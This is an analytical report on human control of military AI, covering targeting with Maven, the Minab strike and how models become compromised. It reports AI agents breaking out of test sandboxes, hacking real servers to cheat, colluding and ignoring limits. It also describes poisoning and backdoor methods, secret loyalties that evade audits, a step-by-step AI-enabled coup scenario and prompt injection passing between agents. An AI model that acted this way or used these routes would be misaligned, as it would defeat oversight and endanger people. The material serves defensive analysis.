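# Keeping Human Control of Military Operations When AI Systems May Be Compromised

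## AI in military command and the meaning of human control

An AI decision-support system analyses information or recommends actions to people who keep the authority to decide. Armed forces now use such systems to sort intelligence, propose targets, pair targets with weapons and draft plans. These uses assume that the system serves its commander's purpose, which a compromised system does not reliably do. An enemy, insider or supplier may have subverted the system by changing or manipulating it. It may instead be misaligned, meaning that its training left it pursuing unintended aims, with no attacker involved. To stay under human direction, a force must be able to notice either problem, stop relying on the system and carry on with the operation.

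### From sensor to strike

Targeting is the clearest example of how a machine's recommendation reaches a commander, and the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 has made many of the details public. The targeting process is older than the software. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A weapons specialist matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders that send units out.

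Much of this now runs through the Maven Smart System, a platform that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The version used by U.S. Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Vision models search live satellite and drone pictures and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. When the user selects a box, the system shows which nearby forces could attack the target, and an algorithm ranks them. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the strike and watch the result in the same system.

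| Step | What happens | What AI does now |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Satellites, drones, radar and intercepts produce pictures and signals | Takes these in as raw material |
| Fusion | Staff combine the sources into one picture | Finds patterns across feeds that the software has merged on one map |
| Target nomination | Someone puts forward an object or place as a target | Detects and labels candidates |
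| Ranking | Staff set priorities and match targets with weapons | Helps order the list; proposes and ranks ways to strike |
| Review | Analysts check the identification; a lawyer advises | Summarises reports for the people who check |
| Approval | A commander accepts or refuses | Nothing; a person decides |
| Strike | A unit attacks | Nothing; the order passes through the same software |
| Assessment | Staff judge the damage and whether to strike again | Helps analyse the result |

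American policy still requires people to select every target, Defense One notes, so people still review and approve them. But by the time a target reaches a reviewer, software has picked it out of the data, placed it in a queue and suggested what to hit it with. The force also uses the same platform to assess its strikes, which is when it might discover its mistakes.

Accounts differ on what the large language model inside Maven contributes. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that CENTCOM used Anthropic's model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task is sifting and summarising intelligence reports. The narrower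 description is probably more accurate, since Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any large language model. The Pentagon's AI chief also credited xAI's Grok, in a sworn statement, with helping to deliver 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. The difference between nominating targets and summarising intelligence matters less for human control than it may seem, because an officer who reads a summary instead of the reports relies on the model to include what matters.

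### The scale of use

With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, Operation Epic Fury. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry call it more than double the tempo at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the Iraq comparison is right, the US military could already hit several hundred targets a day in 2003, so CSIS's tenfold increase must refer to something narrower than total strikes, perhaps output per planner.

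*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Arms Control Association) reports a White House count, dated 8 April, of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. That is within CSIS's estimate of 300 to 500 a day for the period after the third week, quoted by Al-Monitor (2026). The count does not cover the whole war, which was still going on in late November when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed its results.

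Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its own access on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). During the 38 days, classified use rose 89 percent month to month, and the daily load at one point reached about 20 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Staff would otherwise go back to those systems if Maven failed.

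GenAI.mil is a separate platform, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to give its workforce commercial AI models, largely for office tasks. The Department of War (2026) counted over 1.6 million users in the first six months. In September an official put the total at 1.7 million out of 3 million personnel, with about half a million using it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly figure higher than this supposed all-time total, so the officials were either counting different things or mistaken. The half million is the more useful figure here, because those people have begun to do their daily work with AI. The Pentagon also plans to put the most capable commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks, which will make office software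 and operational software harder to separate.

### Four conditions of human control

"Human control" often means no more than that a person presses the button. A more demanding definition comes from Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, who treat control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They hold that this takes four things: the ability to keep setting and resetting goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way; and subsystems whose own goals fit the larger one. A compromised AI system breaks the last of these. A commander therefore has to arrange the others so that they survive the break. In practice that comes to four conditions:

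1. Authority to decide. The commander can approve, refuse, change or stop an action, and subordinates will carry out the decision.
2. Information that does not come only from the AI. Some of what the commander knows about a target has reached the staff by a route that the system cannot alter or filter.
3. Time to judge. There are enough minutes per decision to read that information and act on a doubt.
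4. A workable way to act without the AI. Refusing the system's advice leaves the force with something else to do, even if it is slower.

The conditions depend on one another. Authority is of little use to a commander who would have to stop fighting to exercise it, and a second source of information does not help if nobody has time to check it. Each condition can also be met to a greater or lesser degree.

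Chin and colleagues add that control exists at different levels, so a targeting staff may have it while the government above them does not. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, made a related complaint about Iran, telling O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Whether more strikes bring a war closer to its aims is a question of strategy that even a sound targeting system would not settle.

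### Approval without control: the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Defense One reports 175 dead; Iranian state media, cited by KEYT, counted 168 children and 14 adults. The building had once been part of the military base next door but was fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency, whose data CENTCOM relied on, apparently missed the change.

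According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese digest of American press reports, commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch at the Iranian primary school that was later hit. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent entries. Palantir's spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

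Under the four conditions, the people who approved this strike had the authority to refuse it but seem to have lacked independent information. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that without a comparison of old and new images, reviewers working from outdated records had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Time was probably short too. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, drawing on the Washington Post, reports that planners had added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the preceding weeks. Analysts could have acted without the AI by comparing the images by eye, but it is unclear whether anyone asked them to.

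Sources disagree about who or what was to blame. Officials told The New York Times that the cause was more likely a familiar kind of human error than the new technology, and Semafor's sources agree. According to an account relayed by 凤凰网, Pentagon investigators listed excessive reliance on AI among several causes. All of these accounts come from officials talking to reporters, so the details may change. Whichever account is right, a reviewer whose information all comes from one outdated record can review it carefully and still provide no independent check on that record. Adding more reviewers who rely on the same record would not help.

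### Error, loss of service and compromise

None of these accounts suggests that anyone had tampered with Maven. Minab was a case of ordinary error, in which a system and its users work roughly as usual but get a wrong answer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the usual sources of such errors in decision-support systems: settings unlike the training data, scarce or skewed data about the enemy, and confidently worded falsehoods in language models' output. Ordinary errors can kill many people, but they can be studied, and last month's error rate is a fair guide to next month's if conditions stay similar.

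Loss of service is the easiest fault to see, because answers arrive late or stop. The enemy may cut the link, the supplier may withdraw, or computing power may run out. Breaking Defense reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, named a shortage of computing capacity as his biggest fear, ahead of the adversary. Suppliers are also a weak point. Until 2026 the Pentagon depended on a single company for advanced language models on its classified networks, and a senior official told reporters that it could not easily start using others, according to CSIS.

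A compromised AI system keeps answering on time, and most of its answers are right. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) warns that general-purpose models are open to hacking and manipulation, and that they have lied to and schemed against their own users in demonstrations. A subverted system can give sound advice on thousands of targets and bad advice on the one its attacker cares about, so a good record is weak evidence that its next recommendation can be trusted. Correcting the database fixes a stale entry and a spare server restores a lost service, but neither repairs a compromised model, and a spare server running the same model has the same fault. Staff may have no way to tell from a single bad recommendation whether the system is compromised or has made an ordinary error.

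### A fictional targeting cell

In a fictional army corps (a formation of several divisions), a targeting cell of 20 people uses an AI that proposes 300 targets a day. Working by hand, the cell could prepare 30 a day. These numbers are illustrative.

The three numbers do have some basis, though. According to CSIS, about 20 people in the US 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024, matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that had more than 2,000. A rate of 300 targets a day is high for one corps, since it is near the bottom of the range for the whole Iran campaign. The manual rate is the least certain of the three numbers and is probably too high. If the hundredfold saving in staff from those exercises applied in full, 20 people without AI would manage three targets a day.

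If each member of the cell works a 12-hour day, the cell has 240 hours of labour a day. At 30 targets a day by hand, that is 8 hours of work per target. With the AI proposing 300 a day, the cell has at most 48 minutes for each. Reworking just one proposal in ten to the old standard would take all 240 hours. A commander who personally approves all 300 in a 12-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each. Without the AI, the corps would produce 270 fewer targets a day, a loss of nine-tenths of its output.

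## How a military AI system becomes compromised

The fictional targeting cell can rework at most one in ten of the AI's proposals. For the rest, it assumes that the model was sound when it arrived and that nobody has interfered with it since. A model's output depends on text from the public web, data from contractors, the work of its developer's engineers, a series of updates and the intelligence that staff feed it. An attacker can use any of these to compromise the model, and a model can also become misaligned in training without an attacker.

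| Route | Who could do it | Access needed | What the staff would probably see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | A state, a terrorist group or a lone hobbyist | None inside the developer, if the data comes from the public web | Normal work until the trigger appears |
| Tampering by an insider or supplier | An engineer, contractor or executive, perhaps recruited by a foreign service | The developer's private training data or model files | Normal work, with rare failures that suit the attacker |
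| Altered update | An intruder or insider in the delivery chain | The place that stores or sends out the model | A routine new version |
| False data or hidden instructions | An enemy in the field | Any source that the system reads | A plausible answer that rests on a bad source |
| Misalignment | Nobody | None | Good results until conditions differ from training |

### Poisoned training data

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Data poisoning means planting documents there that teach a model something its developer did not intend, such as a backdoor. In *AI Integrity*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider this a relatively easy attack because it needs no access to the developer. It is also imprecise, because the attacker cannot tell whether the documents will get past the developer's filters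 or what the model will learn from them. They cite one real case, from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get around the model's safety restrictions.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller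 sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times.

Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The team measured the change in perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

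The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later, smaller round of training that shapes a model's behaviour. The backdoor in this case made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and using a hundred times as many clean examples made little difference.

These experiments left out much of what an attacker would need, so poisoning may be harder than the results suggest. Gibberish is easy to notice, and Souly and colleagues do not know whether subtler behaviour would take more poisoned documents. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened another of their backdoors, which switched the model from English to German. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in web text would survive the safety training that developers do before release. Banerjee and Aarne take the experiment to suggest that a few documents could poison a model of any size, but the largest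 model tested had 13 billion parameters.

An older experiment, published in January 2024 as *Sleeper Agents* by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether backdoors survive safety training. The team trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then to do harm. According to *Off Target* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), these models passed standard safety evaluations and the backdoors persisted through further safety training. (*Off Target* misdates the paper to 2025.) But Hubinger's team controlled the training and put the backdoors in directly, as an insider could. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that a backdoor planted from inside can last, while the newer experiment shows that an outsider can plant one with little effort. Neither tested whether a backdoor planted through a poisoned web page would survive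 into a finished, safety-trained product.

An attacker must also get the trigger in front of the military system, which may be easy in war. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a drone that works normally until it detects a particular visual marker on the battlefield, then fails to engage. An enemy could paint such a marker on its own vehicles.

### Insiders and suppliers

Most of the data for the later stages of training is private, so poisoning it usually requires an insider, who can study the developer's filters and write examples that will pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers also check this data less strictly than text from the web, because they expect attacks to come from outside. Much of the private data comes from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. According to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), developers have reportedly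 fine-tuned models on Pentagon data, so the people who prepare that data could also poison it.

Banerjee and Aarne rate an attack by a state as most likely and one by an insider as moderately likely, though a state may recruit an insider. Engineers who handle training data and model files have the most direct access. Executives can override security controls and pass off unusual access as company business. Fear of prosecution deters some people, but no court has settled whether American computer-fraud law covers an employee who uses authorized access to subvert a model.

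Clumsy tampering would probably never reach a military user, because damage to a model's parameters lowers its performance and the developer can compare the model with saved copies. A careful attacker wants the model to keep performing well so that the force keeps using it. In the fictional targeting cell, a subverted system might omit one type of enemy missile launcher and propose 299 targets instead of 300. The reviewers would check those 299 and would have no reason to notice the omission unless they had heard of that launcher from another source.

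### Secret loyalties and the seizure of power

A simple backdoor ties one trigger to one response. A secret loyalty is broader, because the model favours a particular person, company or state and may do so in ways nobody specified in advance. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, calls the beneficiary the principal and gives an adversary state and an AI company executive as examples.

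In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to encourage users with extreme views to act on them when this would help one particular politician. The models did so in about 70 percent of conversations that met those conditions, but in at most 1 percent of similar conversations about a different politician. Auditors who could only question the models rarely detected the loyalty. The loyalty was narrow and the behaviour crude. A model that looked for its own opportunities to help its principal would be more dangerous, but in January 2026 Banerjee and Aarne thought that models were not yet capable enough to do this.

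The position paper cites a deployed model, xAI's Grok 4, which systematically consulted the views of the company's owner, Elon Musk, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. The case shows that a model can give one person's views special weight without its users being told, although consulting someone's opinions is very different from working for their interests. Grok is one of the models that the Pentagon credits with a part in the Iran strikes.

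The most serious version of the concern is a coup. Anyone who wants to seize power by force has so far needed soldiers to go along with it, and soldiers can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a leader might do without them:

1. The head of an AI company replaces its engineers with AI systems that follow orders.
2. The head tells those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal.
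3. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor.
4. The armed forces buy systems based on these models, which pass the security tests.
5. On the principal's order, the military systems seize power.

A government official or a foreign state could also give a military AI system a secret loyalty, but Forethought considers company leaders the greater danger because they control the training. A head of state can press openly for military systems that put the leader's orders above the law.

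The scenario depends on large assumptions. AI must surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and cyber attack, and there must be enough autonomous weapons, though Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups. The insertion must also go unnoticed. In April 2025 Forethought thought this would be very difficult with a prominent model, because too many people would be involved. That safeguard weakens as AI takes over development work. CNAS describes models that already write training code and help evaluate their successors.

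Today's decision-support systems do not command troops, so they could not carry out the last step. They could take smaller actions, such as giving misleading advice to their principal's opponents.

### Altered updates

In a model swap, an attacker trains a poisoned copy of a model elsewhere and uses it to replace the clean one after delivery. The attacker needs access to the supplier's release system or to the military network that hosts the model. The poisoned copy looks like any other new version to staff, who would probably attribute small changes in its behaviour to the upgrade.

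Banerjee and Aarne recommend defending the model file with a checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The developer signs the code at each stage, and the recipient recomputes it on arrival. This works well against a swapped file but can't detect poisoning that happened before the developer signed, because the signature only proves that the file is the one the developer meant to send.

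A signature is also only as secure as the machines that produce it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents the company was testing (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) gained administrator control of an internal service that distributes software packages and obtained its signing key. Anthropic reported a separate incident in which a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. These incidents show that current AI, and therefore any attacker who uses it, can compromise software supply chains, although neither account describes a swapped model.

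### False data and hidden instructions

An adversary who cannot alter the model can still influence some of the data it uses, which in Maven's case comes from many sources. A decoy or a forged report misleads the system much as it would mislead an analyst. The school at Minab shows how serious the effects of one wrong entry can be, although that entry was an outdated record that nobody had planted.

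Hidden instructions exploit a weakness specific to language models, which receive their instructions and the material they analyze as one stream of text. A sentence inside a captured document or a public post can therefore work as a command. The system might then leave a unit out of its summary or rate a source as reliable, and the analyst would see nothing unusual in the summary.

The danger grows when AI systems pass work to one another. OpenAI found that its agents in the July incident did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. One agent had paused over an action it described as unauthorised, and another then sent it a message to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. In a military staff, one model may summarise reports while a second ranks targets from the summaries. An instruction that gets into the first model can then reach the second looking like the staff's own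 work.

This route at least leaves evidence that people can read, because the false report or planted sentence is in a file that an analyst may find by tracing an answer back to its sources. The remedy also differs, because the model is intact, and reinstalling it won't prevent the same mistake the next time it reads the file.

### Misalignment without an attacker

Armed forces have long dealt with unreliable machines. In 1991 a timing error in the software of an American Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down two allied aircraft. Such accidents led to decades of investment in testing. CNAS considers this testing reasonably effective for conventional software, where engineers can trace the rules the program follows. They cannot trace a neural network's behaviour in the same way, because it comes from learned parameters.

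CNAS argues that misalignment differs from unreliability in three ways. First, better capabilities usually help an unreliable system but can make a misaligned one worse. A system that has learned to target the wrong things, for example, gets better at finding them. Second, a misaligned system can do well in tests, because the wrong aim and the right one may lead to the same behaviour until conditions change. Third, a misaligned system's errors are more likely to compound because they all serve the same wrong aim, whereas an unreliable system may correct itself.

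Two experiments that CNAS describes show how an AI system can learn the wrong goal. In one, a robotic arm was supposed to learn to grasp an object from the ratings of people watching through a camera. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. In the other, a game-playing agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went right.

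A developer might, for example, train a military system to propose targets and reward it whenever analysts approve one. The system would then learn to propose targets that analysts approve, which are the same as valid targets only when the analysts are well informed. Such a system would have been rewarded for proposing the school at Minab. Nobody has suggested that Maven works like this.

CNAS's distinction between ordinary error and misalignment is not sharp. The agent that missed the coin had met conditions unlike its training, which CSET also lists as an ordinary source of error. The two differ only in the pattern across many errors and in the remedy. Random errors go in different directions and partly cancel out, while a misaligned system errs repeatedly in the same direction, and making it more accurate does not help.

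The problem of models learning unintended aims has become more pressing because, since late 2024, a growing share of progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and so also rewards any shortcut that earns a high score. War adds to the problem because it produces novel and deceptive situations, where a learned aim is most likely to diverge from the intended one.

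### Contrived tests and real incidents

Until the summer of 2026, sceptics could reasonably argue that the worst behaviour came from artificial tests. In the best-known test, from June 2025, Anthropic gave leading models access to email in a simulated company. Emails showed that an executive was having an affair and that the company planned to shut the model down, and the models regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics objected that no real workplace would contain so many cues for bad behaviour at once, and CNAS conceded in March 2026 that misalignment had so far been more severe in experiments than in use. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

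Artificial tests can also make a model look safer than it is. CNAS notes that in some misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80 percent of the time that it might be under evaluation, and that it misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with awareness of being tested.

OpenAI then disclosed that its models had broken into real systems. In July 2026 it was testing several models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out, worked together through unauthorised channels, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems.

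No person told the agents to attack. OpenAI names attempts to cheat on the test as a primary cause, along with tasks that may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Many agents kept attacking after they had the right answer because they wrongly believed the scoring required more.

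OpenAI was also slow to notice. A team there saw some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what it meant. The alert that led OpenAI to the break-in came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

Anthropic found four incidents involving its own models, all during hacking exercises. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic at first described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. One model recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and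 the model assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

OpenAI disclosed six further incidents in September (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). By 26 September it had warned over 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). In October it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these as critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). There may be others, since companies are under less pressure to reveal incidents that stay inside their own systems (CNAS, *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot*, 2026).

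The sceptic's answer now holds only in a narrower form, because these were real computers with real owners. In the incidents that the two companies have described in detail, the models were taking hacking tests without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Its models never left the task they had been given and did not hide what they had done. When Anthropic recreated part of the worst incident, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with roughly 80 percent for the model involved. The evidence shows models that pursued an assigned task past the limits their operators had set and explained away evidence that they should stop, but it does not show a model with a long-term plan of its own.

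For a targeting staff, mistaking a real company for a fictional one because the names match is a serious failure of target identification. A system that only writes summaries cannot break into a server, but it can interpret doubtful evidence in whatever way lets it finish its task. Some military work also closely resembles those tests. Pistillo and colleagues note that the US National Security Agency reportedly uses limited-release models to look for exploitable weaknesses in computer systems.

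### The model as an insider

Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at the testing organisation Apollo Research, want governments to treat AI models in sensitive posts as possible insider risks, as they do employees with security clearances. American policy defines an insider threat as someone with authorised access who uses it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. Pistillo and colleagues argue that models now meet both parts of this definition. The Pentagon runs them on classified networks, and tests have shown them leaking information, sabotaging work and lying about it. Yet most of the existing rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so a model with the same access as a cleared analyst may fall outside them. Pistillo and colleagues propose adversarial tests in the setting where the model will work, continuous monitoring, and controls that limit the damage if the tests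 and monitoring fail.

They acknowledge that behaviour in adversarial tests may not carry over to deployment. Their argument still holds if it doesn't, because the definition covers carelessness as well as malice. A security officer can limit what a model can access without first deciding whether it intends anything.

The claim that the two kinds of insider are "functionally indistinguishable" goes too far, though. A human traitor works in one office, while a flaw in a model is present wherever the force runs that model. A model has no career or liberty to lose, so the threat of prison does not deter it. But unlike with a spy, investigators can rerun a model from just before it went wrong and change the evidence it was given, as Anthropic did after its incidents.

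Insider-risk programmes also watch for individuals who behave oddly, but a compromised model may behave exactly as its institution has come to expect. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) use "institutional compromise" to describe cases in which an AI agent with a legitimate job goes beyond what its operators intended. Their example is an Amazon coding agent that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. They warn that as an agent proves useful, people check its work less and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate.

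### The public record

None of these studies and disclosures reports a confirmed compromise of an AI system in military use. The one real poisoning case that Banerjee and Aarne cite is civilian, and their example of a backdoored drone is hypothetical. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened in the companies' own tests. The evidence for each route therefore comes from laboratories and civilian systems, and applying it to AI used by a targeting staff is an inference.

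The lack of a public case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Staff would not notice a good backdoor, and a government that did find one would have reasons to keep it secret. Statements that no case is known can also become outdated quickly. On 23 June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed a real incident of AI escaping human control. Four weeks later, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

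## How forces train for jamming, spoofing and lost communications

No armed force has publicly described continuing to fight with a compromised AI system, so the closest experience comes from electronic attack. Soldiers have long practised what to do when a radio fills with noise, a navigation receiver shows the wrong position or an impostor on the network gives orders in the commander's name. Some of these procedures would also help a staff that can no longer trust its AI, but others depend on features of radio that AI systems lack.

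### What each attack does to a unit

Jamming drowns out a radio or navigation signal so that nobody can use it. The U.S. Army's electronic warfare techniques manual, *ATP 3-12.3* (2023), divides it into obvious and subtle kinds. Obvious jamming is audible and may sound like bagpipes or a seagull, or consist of recorded screams and laughter. Subtle jamming is silent. The radio seems normal but receives nothing, so the operator may assume it is broken. Operators often mistake even loud random noise for bad atmospheric conditions.

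The effects of jamming last only while the jammer is transmitting within range, usually for seconds or minutes, and they depend on power and distance. A jammed unit may lose contact with its headquarters but keep its internal network. In one of the manual's examples, a jammer cuts a tank company off from its command post, but the tanks can still talk to one another because they are close together.

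Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver takes for the real one. A spoofed navigation receiver shows a believable but wrong position, and the unit passes the error on whenever it reports where it is. On a voice network, an impostor copies the unit's call signs and radio procedures and issues instructions. According to the U.S. Army, such deception can send a unit to the wrong place, direct weapons at the wrong target or delay an attack. An enemy who subverted a targeting system would want much the same results.

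Communications also fail without enemy action, when equipment breaks or a supplier's service goes down. To the operator, these failures can look exactly like subtle jamming.

### Finding the fault and switching channels

Operators first work out what is wrong. The U.S. Army gives them a six-step drill: check the frequency, cables and encryption; note when the interference starts and stops; describe it; identify other transmitters in the area; ask neighbouring units whether they have the same problem; and send a report. Operators can also disconnect the antenna. If the noise continues, the fault is probably inside the radio. The drill is partly meant to keep soldiers from blaming the wrong equipment. They know that the devices they carry to block roadside bombs are jammers, so they may blame them for a fault caused by a loose cable and then lose confidence in equipment that protects them.

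If the cause is jamming, the operator keeps transmitting, because the enemy usually pauses to listen and silence would show that the jamming had worked. The unit can raise its power, move the antenna, set up a relay or change frequency, perhaps leaving dummy stations on the old frequency to hide the move.

When none of this works, the unit turns to its PACE plan, which lists four ways to communicate in order of use: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. The table combines three sources. MITRE's *Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment* (2026) reproduces definitions from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. Breaking Defense's *Picking up the PACE* (2026) describes what a soldier might hear at a field exercise. The last column is a worked example for the link between a division and its theatre headquarters, taken from the *PACE Communications Card* (2025) by the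 Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point.

| Level | Definition | Field exercise | Division to theatre headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | The best and intended method | Secure FM radio | Shared online room with Maven's map |
| Alternate | Common, but less good | Satellite call | Short satellite bursts |
| Contingency | Slower or less reliable, but does the job | High-frequency radio | Backup network route or encrypted email |
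| Emergency | Last resort, which may delay operations | Infrared strobe light or a runner | High-frequency voice radio or a courier with paper orders |

The card also sets out when to switch. A division leaves its primary channel if it misses two quarter-hourly checks in a row, loses more than half its data packets for ten minutes or gets an alarm about false navigation signals. After two failed authentication attempts, it goes straight to the emergency level. Nearly all of these triggers measure whether messages arrive and come from the right sender. One depends on whether the contents are right. If shells land in unexpected places, or map coordinates drift by more than 100 metres, the division stops the automatic exchange of fire missions with allies and goes back to voice and paper until it has reviewed what happened.

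### Working with less contact

Troops can find their position with a map and compass, or a sextant and the stars, without relying on a signal that an enemy could fake. They can also use these methods to detect a false satellite position. The methods are slower and less precise than satellite navigation, and useless without practice. Two maps that use different reference systems can give different coordinates for the same point, so the Modern War Institute card has operators name the reference system every time and read coordinates back.

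Units also choose to go quiet, because any transmission can show the enemy where they are. "Emissions equals target," Lt. Gen. Matthew McFarlane, who commands the Army's I Corps, said at a conference covered by Breaking Defense. The U.S. Army has five levels of emission control and treats the third, amber, as normal. When operators do transmit, they can use the lowest power that works, put the antenna behind a hill and write messages out before sending them. Army analysts found that most radio traffic in exercises is explanation rather than orders, so a unit that has planned and rehearsed well can do without much of it.

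Soldiers use authentication to guard against impostors. The receiver asks for an agreed word, which someone who has only copied a voice and a call sign will not know. The Modern War Institute card has a new eight-character code every six hours and a two-word challenge and reply that changes daily. Paper orders need a unit stamp or an ink signature, and for some links a spoken password as well. The U.S. Army's *GTA 11-01-008*, an undated training aid, also instructs operators to "always BE SUSPICIOUS."

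Planners decide before take-off what an aircraft will do if it loses contact with the ground. The U.S. Army has a jamming aircraft, crewed or uncrewed, continue the mission in the original request unless planners wrote a different instruction into that request. Many small drones have a comparable setting that makes them fly home, land or hold their position when the link drops.

People can do better than a fixed setting if they know what the order was for. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. An earlier edition of the U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0*, its manual on command, describes the aim as "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". Suppose a company is ordered to seize a bridge so that the division can cross by dawn, but arrives to find the bridge destroyed and the radio dead. The company can no longer carry out the order,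 but if it knows the purpose, it can look for a place to ford the river.

### The opposing force at the National Training Center

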